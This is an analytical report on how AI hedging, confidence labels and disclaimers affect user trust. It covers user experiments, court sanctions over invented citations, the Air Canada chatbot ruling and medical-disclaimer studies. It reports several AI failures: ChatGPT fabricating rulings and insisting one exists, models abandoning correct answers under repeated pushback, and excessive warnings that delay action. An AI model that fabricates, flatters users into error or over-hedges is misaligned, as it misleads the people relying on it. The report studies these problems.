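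Each person in the experiment saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or taking a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. Below the answer, the screenshot showed a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a speech bubble, source icons, source icons with matching wording in the answer, or nothing. Participants rated the answer, learned whether it was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

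Before learning which answers were right, people could hardly tell them from the wrong ones. They rated the right answers an average of 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and the wrong ones 3.63, even though one wrong answer advised five times the usual starting dose of the drug. Answers with high-confidence indicators averaged 3.77 and those with low-confidence indicators 3.62. The indicators' effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so on this measure they failed the test for a good hedge. This is unsurprising, since the researchers assigned high and low confidence without regard to correctness and participants had little reason to check. Answers marked as low confidence still scored above the middle of the scale, which is more worrying.

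Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust or their overall impression of the chatbot. Correctness had a much larger effect on trust, which rose by an average of 0.45 points after right answers and fell by 1.42 after wrong ones. Indicators could still be useful, because they are meant to help people who don't yet know whether an answer is right.

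After people learned which answers were right, trust fell by 0.57 points for high-confidence indicators and 0.41 for low-confidence ones, across right and wrong answers together. Warren and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer cautious indicators, because people punish confident mistakes more harshly. But high-confidence answers generally got better ratings to begin with, so the extra 0.16-point drop may only have cancelled that initial advantage. Comparing the final levels of trust would show whether people ended up trusting the confident chatbot less.

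### When an AI's answer replaces "I don't know"

The experiments so far mostly measured whether people accept an AI's answer. An available answer can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. In each, participants were given six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

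In the first experiment, people without AI withheld an answer on 36% of the questions, while people who could consult a language model did so on only 6%. In a repeat of the experiment using saved wrong answers from the same model, the rates were 44% and 3%, respectively.

Three larger experiments added financial incentives. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining cost nothing. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

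| Experiment | Withheld, no AI | Withheld, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Second, with money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Third, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Third, with money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fourth, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fourth, with money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Putting money at stake made people with AI somewhat more careful. They asked for its advice less often when they had a choice, and got more answers right, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without it. Only the second experiment (counting the first and its repeat as one) asked about confidence. With no money at stake, people with AI got far fewer answers right than people without it, yet rated their confidence at 76 out of 100, compared with 30.

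The researchers chose these questions because the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong, so the low accuracy doesn't measure how AI affects people's knowledge in general. The researchers also tried three stronger models, which often answered the same questions correctly but all failed on the hardest one.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But participants didn't know that, and someone whose chatbot is usually right about films could reasonably expect it to be right about a uniform. The drop in correct answers is stronger evidence of a problem, since it means some people gave up answers they would otherwise have got right. Repeating the experiments with an AI that is usually right would show how much of the effect is a reasonable habit.

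None of the five experiments varied hedging, so they can't show whether "I'm not sure, but I think it's red" would have made people more willing to withhold an answer. Hedged answers would be simple to add because the researchers already had a fixed set of wrong answers to show. A third group could see the AI decline to answer. If the hedged answers brought withholding back to near 36%, that would be good evidence that hedges can prevent false beliefs as well as prompt people to check.

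### From experiments to everyday use

In all of these studies, wording changed how much people trusted an answer, but the size of the effect varied. Hedges had a very large effect in Zhou and colleagues' game, a moderate one on Kim and colleagues' medical questions and a tiny one on Warren and colleagues' screenshots. Differences in set-up probably explain much of this variation. The game's players knew almost nothing about the capitals, could freely look up an answer and had little except Marvin's wording to judge by. The medical participants had to do any searching themselves. The people who saw a screenshot had no decision to make. In everyday use, people have their own knowledge, limited time and a real interest in the answer, so hedges are likely to have a smaller effect than in the game. None of these experiments followed people as they looked for information about their own lives.

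The age of the models matters less here than in tests of the models themselves, because "I'm not sure" reads the same whichever model wrote it, and the experimenters controlled the hedges. But newer models are right more often, so it matters more which answers they hedge. If a model is wrong on 10 out of 100 answers and hedges all 100 in the first person, Kim and colleagues' figures imply that the hedges would correct about 0.8 of a mistake and turn about 2.7 right decisions into wrong ones. People also have more experience with chatbots now than in 2023, when few had used one for long.

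The experiments on hedged wording were all in English with US participants. Zhou and colleagues point out that people use hedges very differently across languages and cultures. A literal translation of "I think" may sound more doubtful than the original, or merely polite. A company that offers its chatbot in Japanese and Spanish should test hedges separately in each language instead of translating the ones that worked in English.

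It is also unclear whether readers come to ignore frequent hedges. Kim and colleagues' participants saw only about four in a single session, too few to tell. In Zhou and colleagues' calibrated game, about half of the answers sounded doubtful and players paid more attention to the hedges over time, but every hedge marked a wrong answer. A real model's hedges are much less reliable. If 95% of a chatbot's hedged answers are right, its users have good reason to stop checking them, so the accuracy of hedges may matter more than their frequency.

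An experiment could test whether people learn to ignore hedges because hedged answers usually turn out to be right or because they see hedges too often. Researchers could give people a chatbot for several weeks and vary how many of its answers are hedged and how many of the hedged answers are wrong. In the first and last weeks, they would plant a few harmless wrong answers with hedges and compare how often people relied on them. If reliance rose only among people whose chatbot had mostly hedged correct answers, better-placed hedges would solve the problem. If it also rose among people whose chatbot hedged often and accurately, the chatbot would need to hedge less often, even when it has good reason for doubt.

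## When overconfidence and excess hedging cause harm

An overconfident answer usually does damage only if four conditions hold:

- The answer is wrong.
- The reader can't easily tell.
- The reader acts on it without checking.
- The action is costly or hard to undo.

Most wrong answers do little harm, either because people notice the error or because it has no serious consequences. Nearly every cook will notice that a recipe shouldn't call for a kilogram of salt. A wrong release date for a film may go unnoticed, but it seldom harms anyone.

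The average harm from an answer is roughly the chance that it is wrong, times the chance that the reader then acts on it without checking, times the cost of acting on it. If 5% of answers are wrong, readers act on 80% of those without checking, and each such mistake costs £50, the average harm is £2 per answer. A hedge that cuts the 80% to 40% halves the harm to £1, even though just as many answers are wrong. Blaming a confident tone for a real accident therefore requires evidence that the same wrong answer, worded with more doubt, would have made the reader check or hold back. Court papers and news reports rarely contain such evidence.

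### Invented cases in court

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel that gives passengers two years to sue. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz needed rulings that an airline's bankruptcy pauses this time limit. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine". He cited the rulings it produced in a March 2023 filing, which his colleague Peter LoDuca signed without reading any of them.

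In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after six of the rulings they cited turned out not to exist. Much of his criticism was that the lawyers stood by the cases for more than two months after Avianca reported that it couldn't find them. Castel wrote that the record would look "quite different" if they had owned up promptly.

Three of the conditions for harm clearly held, but one did not, because the mistake was easy to detect. Schwartz knew of free websites that display a ruling when someone enters its citation. He entered the citation for a case called "Varghese", found nothing, and cited the case anyway. He told the court he had supposed the case might be unpublished or hard to get, because he "just never thought it could be made up".

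It is hard to say how much ChatGPT's tone mattered. Its first reply hedged that the answer "depends on the laws of the country" where the lawsuit is filed. This was bad guidance, since courts have generally held that the treaty is meant to set the same time limit everywhere. ChatGPT then stated flatly that bankruptcy pauses the limit, without citing any cases. When Schwartz asked for cases, it supplied names, judges and page numbers, and he later listed such details among his reasons for believing the cases were real. Citations don't normally include words like "probably", so their precise detail may have reassured him more than any confident phrase.

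The most striking example of overconfidence is ChatGPT's assurance that "Varghese" does "indeed exist". Schwartz's first affidavit suggested that this had misled him before he filed. In a later declaration, he said he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, and that the reply confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT was unreliable. If that is true, the assurance came too late to cause any harm. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith, so Schwartz's word is weak evidence either way. But Schwartz himself said he was misled by a belief about ChatGPT that he held before he read any of its answers.

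Courts have dealt with many more such filings since. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. Charlotin listed 1,398 by early May 2026. On 10 October the database listed 2,184, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026). It grew by about five cases a day both before and after May, so the pace of new cases may be levelling off. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these totals without knowing how many filings people prepare with AI.

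The people involved differ a good deal in how well they could spot a fake. Of the 50 newest entries in May, 28 concerned people representing themselves and 18 concerned lawyers. Three others concerned judges or arbitrators, and a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on rulings that didn't exist. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that search for documents before answering still made things up 17% to 33% of the time.

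Penalties have grown too. In June 2026 an Ontario lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called this the highest such figure in Canada. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark suit in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a brief were invented. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. The judge entered judgment against his client in February 2026, and in October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

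That lawyer's conduct is good evidence that a hedge would not always help. After the judge ordered him to explain the first brief, he filed a response with another false citation, then a draft reply with one more. He still didn't check his citations after a court order, which is a far stronger warning than "I may be mistaken".

A more specific warning might have helped Stephen Aarons, a defence lawyer in New Mexico. International Business Times' *New Mexico Lawyer Fined $5,000 and Held in Contempt* reports that he gave ChatGPT a computer-generated trial transcript and expected "a bulletproof summary". His brief in a murder appeal then contained testimony from witnesses who didn't exist. The state's supreme court fined him in September 2026, and a public defender took over the appeal of his client, who is serving a life sentence. If the summary had included a transcript page for each witness,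 or marked where none could be found, Aarons could have caught the inventions in minutes. But he told Reuters that he hadn't fully understood how much such tools make up, so he might not have checked.

Charlotin's database has more than 2,000 cases of people filing AI's mistakes in court without checking them. It records the tool, the kind of fabrication and the penalty, but not how the tool worded its answer, so it can't show how often people skipped the check because the answer sounded confident.

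### Air Canada's refund

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. In fact, Air Canada didn't accept applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price flights, applied within the 90 days and got no refund.

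In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024), writing for a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages, after its chatbot misstated a policy. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found it there. Rivers answered that customers have no reason to think one part of a company's website is more trustworthy than another.

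All four conditions held here. The false rule sounded ordinary, nothing prompted Moffatt to doubt it, and Moffatt would not have paid full fare to fly at short notice. Rivers made no finding about the chatbot's tone, because the claim depended only on whether the information was wrong and whether relying on it was reasonable. Air Canada did not say what kind of program the chatbot was. The conversation took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may not have involved a large language model.

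Still, a hedge would have been more likely to work here than in the court filings. Moffatt phoned Air Canada the same day to ask what the reduced fare would be. If the chatbot had added "please confirm that you can apply after travelling", Moffatt could have asked about that in the same call. A correct answer would have been better than a hedge, and Air Canada could have made the chatbot give one because it knew its own policy.

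### A night on Mount Shasta

In late August 2026, three inexperienced hikers climbed Mount Shasta in northern California after planning the trip with Google's Gemini. They left camp at 3 a.m. and reached the summit at 7 p.m., seven hours after the recommended turnaround time, according to CBS News' *Hikers rescued from California's Mount Shasta*. They lost the route in the dark, one of them injured a knee, and they spent the night in a canyon before rescuers reached them. The sheriff's office said Gemini had advised them to bring "far less food and water" than they needed.

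The advice may not have been wrong for the trip the hikers had described. They had planned an eight-hour ascent, but it took sixteen. Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026) reports that Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, said Gemini's information "wasn't terrible" and also blamed the hikers' own decisions. A packing list that suits eight hours becomes dangerous when the climb takes much longer, so the most useful qualification would have been a condition: "This is enough for eight hours. If you aren't at the top by noon, turn back." Neither report says whether Gemini gave a turnaround time.

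Neither report quotes Gemini's answers, so readers can't tell whether its tone contributed. Meyers suspected that relying on AI can make beginners too confident in their own mountaineering. Even accurate, well-hedged answers could have that effect by making beginners feel well prepared for a hard climb. He had seen two other incidents involving AI that year. One visitor carried a very poor AI-generated map, and another was camping in a prohibited area because, she said, ChatGPT had told her she could. Of the three incidents, the camping one is the clearest case of someone relying on a wrong answer, and it did the least damage.

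### Warnings on medical answers

Health questions meet the conditions for harm more easily than most because few readers can judge a dose or a diagnosis for themselves, and some mistakes are permanent. In the screenshot experiment described earlier, people could hardly tell wrong answers from right ones.

Warnings would do the most good if they appeared mainly where answers are dangerous. For each of ten fictional eye emergencies, *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* compared the share of answers that could have caused harm with the share that carried a disclaimer, such as a statement that the AI is not a physician. For DeepSeek R1, the two shares had almost no linear correlation, so a reader who took the disclaimer as a sign of danger would have learned almost nothing. Ten cases are too few to be conclusive, since a measured correlation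 of zero would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about -0.6 to 0.6.

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025), a larger study, found a similar mismatch between topics. It tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 health questions, each asked three times. Across all the models, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment and 12.6% of those about mental health. They appeared in only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of those about medicines and their interactions, even though a wrong answer about combining two drugs is among the easiest to act on at home.

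With medical images, the models did better at matching disclaimers to severity. GPT-4 Turbo added a disclaimer to 34% of its mammogram readings overall and to 52% of those with the most suspicious findings. A disclaimer can alert a patient that the mammogram looks serious, but it doesn't show how likely the model is to have misread it.

Models that read images more accurately also gave fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. Sharma and colleagues see this as a danger, because even an accurate model can't replace a doctor. But a more accurate model makes fewer errors to warn about. Newer models also tend to be more accurate, so the correlation may only mean that developers dropped disclaimers in the same years that accuracy rose.

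Even when a medical risk is known, a model may describe it with a phrase that doesn't match the number. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues included cancer and severe drug reactions among the six subjects in their test of probability phrases, and found that the subject alone could change how well a model's phrases matched the numbers. Giving the models summary figures reduced this effect. They also cite earlier work in which models were less likely to explain a probability when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious, even though people in those situations most need an estimate.

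A confident statement can mislead even when it is true. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency put processed meat in its top category of carcinogens, and the announcement caused widespread alarm. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues explain that the category describes whether something can cause cancer, not how much it raises the risk. A model that answers "Yes, bacon causes cancer" without giving the size of the increase misleads in the same way, and hedging the "yes" would not fix this.

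### How common disclaimers are

Sharma and colleagues found that the share of answers to health questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 12.4% in 2023, 7.5% in 2024 and 0.97% in 2025. They counted only explicit statements that the model isn't a medical professional or can't give medical advice, so "I suggest you consult your physician" didn't count.

The trend is real for some companies' models, but the averages depend heavily on which models they include. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash added disclaimers to 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 2.5%. The figures for images are harder to accept. The paper reports a fall from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. But it also reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, still added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its readings, depending on the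 type of image. A simple average over the four models is about 10%, which would mean that disclaimers on images roughly halved.

Other studies found far more disclaimers. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* used a much broader definition and found that 99% of answers contained a disclaimer or advice to see a professional. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested newer models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on low back pain. It found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions but only 28% of answers about images.

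Different definitions of a disclaimer explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays, used a definition close to Sharma and colleagues' and found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers. Sharma and colleagues found none in the November 2024 version's answers about mammograms. The two studies worded their questions differently and may have used different versions of GPT-4o, and either difference could matter a great deal. Claims that chatbots have stopped warning patients, or always warn them, should specify the model, the question and the definition of a disclaimer.

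### The cost of too much caution

Needless caution causes harm when its wording makes a reader give up on a right answer or delay acting on it, and this leads to a worse outcome. Someone who reads four sentences of warnings before "call an ambulance now" may lose time or stop reading. In the experiment on medical questions described earlier, impersonal hedges on right answers cut readers' accuracy by nearly 12 points.

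Few cases of harm from excess hedging are documented, but this is weak evidence that such harm is rare. People can sue over a wrong answer, and a climb that fails because of one can make the news. A person who ignores correct advice because it sounded doubtful will usually never find out that it was correct.

Studies often group together three kinds of statement that are better kept separate. "I'm an AI, not a doctor" describes the speaker, "See a doctor today if the pain spreads to your arm" gives advice, and "This is probably a muscle strain" describes how likely the answer is to be right. Like an empty hedge, a statement about the speaker is true of every answer, so it can't help anyone choose which answers to check.

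Advice to see a professional can inform the reader if it varies with the problem. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns* found that recent models were more likely to give explicit and urgent referrals in urgent cases. A reader can act on the difference between being told to go to hospital tonight and being told to mention a symptom at the next appointment.

Disclaimers may serve the developer better than the reader. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* found that warnings and refusals depended more on changes to the chatbots than on the complaint. It concludes that such warnings may be needed to limit companies' liability but are unlikely to improve users' trust or health while they remain inconsistent. The study can't show what the companies intended. The Air Canada decision also shows that pointing to correct information elsewhere doesn't always protect a company.

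### Giving way under pushback

A model can also give a correct answer and then abandon it when the user objects. The user then keeps their original mistake and thinks an AI has confirmed it, which may be worse than never having asked.

Financial Express describes a 2026 experiment from the University of Arizona, published in *Scientific Reports*. Rodriguez, Hansen and colleagues wrote 100 false statements, such as "a square has five sides", and repeated each one to models up to 50 times in one conversation. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 at first. After 50 repetitions, it accepted 18. In 34 of the 100 conversations, it switched back and forth between rejecting the claim and accepting it.

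Newer models accepted far fewer false statements under repetition. Across the seven models, the share ranged from 12.3% for ChatGPT 3.5 to about 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models were more likely to accept false claims about which there was little information online. All the models named in the account are at least a generation old now, and few people repeat a falsehood 50 times. A more realistic test would have a user object once or twice, with some confidence, to a correct answer about something obscure.

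An objection is still some evidence, so a model shouldn't ignore it. Suppose a model's confidence in an answer is 90%, and users object to 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. The odds that the answer is right start at 9 to 1. An objection is three times as likely if the answer is wrong, so it cuts the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. With these figures, the model should keep its answer but state it less firmly, as in "I still think it's 1912, though I could be wrong; where did you see 1913?" If the user repeats the objection without a new reason, the repetition adds almost no evidence, and the odds should stay near 3 to 1.

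The same reasoning applies to warnings. A user's annoyance doesn't make a justified warning less justified, and a warning that disappears as soon as the user complains probably had little to do with the risk. The homeopathy researchers often got around chatbots' restrictions on recommending remedies, and the chatbots differed sharply in how they responded to pushback.

### Comparing hedging policies

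A developer has to weigh the mistakes that readers miss against the time they waste checking right answers. In an invented example, a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, 500 of which are wrong. Readers check 20% of plain answers and 60% of hedged ones, and they always find the mistake when they check a wrong answer.

| Policy | Wrong answers left unchecked | Right answers checked needlessly |
|---|---|---|
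| No hedges | 400 | 1,900 |
| Hedge 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones | 260 | 2,280 |
| Hedge the same number of answers at random | 374 | 2,394 |
| Hedge everything | 200 | 5,700 |

Selective hedging hedges 350 wrong answers and 950 right ones. Readers miss 40% of the hedged mistakes, which is 140, and 80% of the 150 unhedged ones, which is 120. Compared with no hedging, readers catch 140 more mistakes but make 380 more needless checks, or about 2.7 for each extra mistake caught. If the developer places the same 1,300 hedges at random, readers catch only 26 more mistakes and make even more needless checks, so most of the benefit comes from hedging the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

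Hedging everything prevents another 60 mistakes but adds 3,420 more needless checks, or 57 for each mistake prevented. If a check takes two minutes, hedging everything is worthwhile only when an unchecked mistake is at least as bad for the reader as losing nearly two hours. That is easily true of a wrong drug dose but almost never of a wrong date for a little-known composer.

That calculation assumes that people keep checking 60% of hedged answers when every answer has a hedge. They have less reason to, since only 5% of the hedged answers are then wrong, compared with 27% under selective hedging. If the checking rate fell below 48%, universal hedging would leave more mistakes unchecked than selective hedging. At 48%, it would still cause twice as many needless checks. If the rate fell to 20%, readers would be treating hedged answers like plain ones, and the hedges would only make every answer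 longer.

Selective hedging may have a benefit not shown in the table, because readers who learn that plain answers are usually reliable may check fewer of them. If the share of plain answers they check drops from 20% to 10%, selective hedging leaves 275 mistakes unchecked instead of 260, but needless checks fall to 1,425. Both figures are lower than those for a chatbot that never hedges. Readers could also check more plain answers, since first-person hedges seemed to make people more suspicious of unhedged answers in the experiment on medical questions.

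Checks also fail more often than assumed in the table. Schwartz looked up "Varghese", found nothing, and decided that the database was at fault. If a quarter of checks fail like this, selective hedging prevents 105 mistakes instead of 140 and takes just as much time. The model could prevent some of the other 35 by saying in the hedge what finding nothing would mean ("if you can't find this case in a legal database, I may have made it up").
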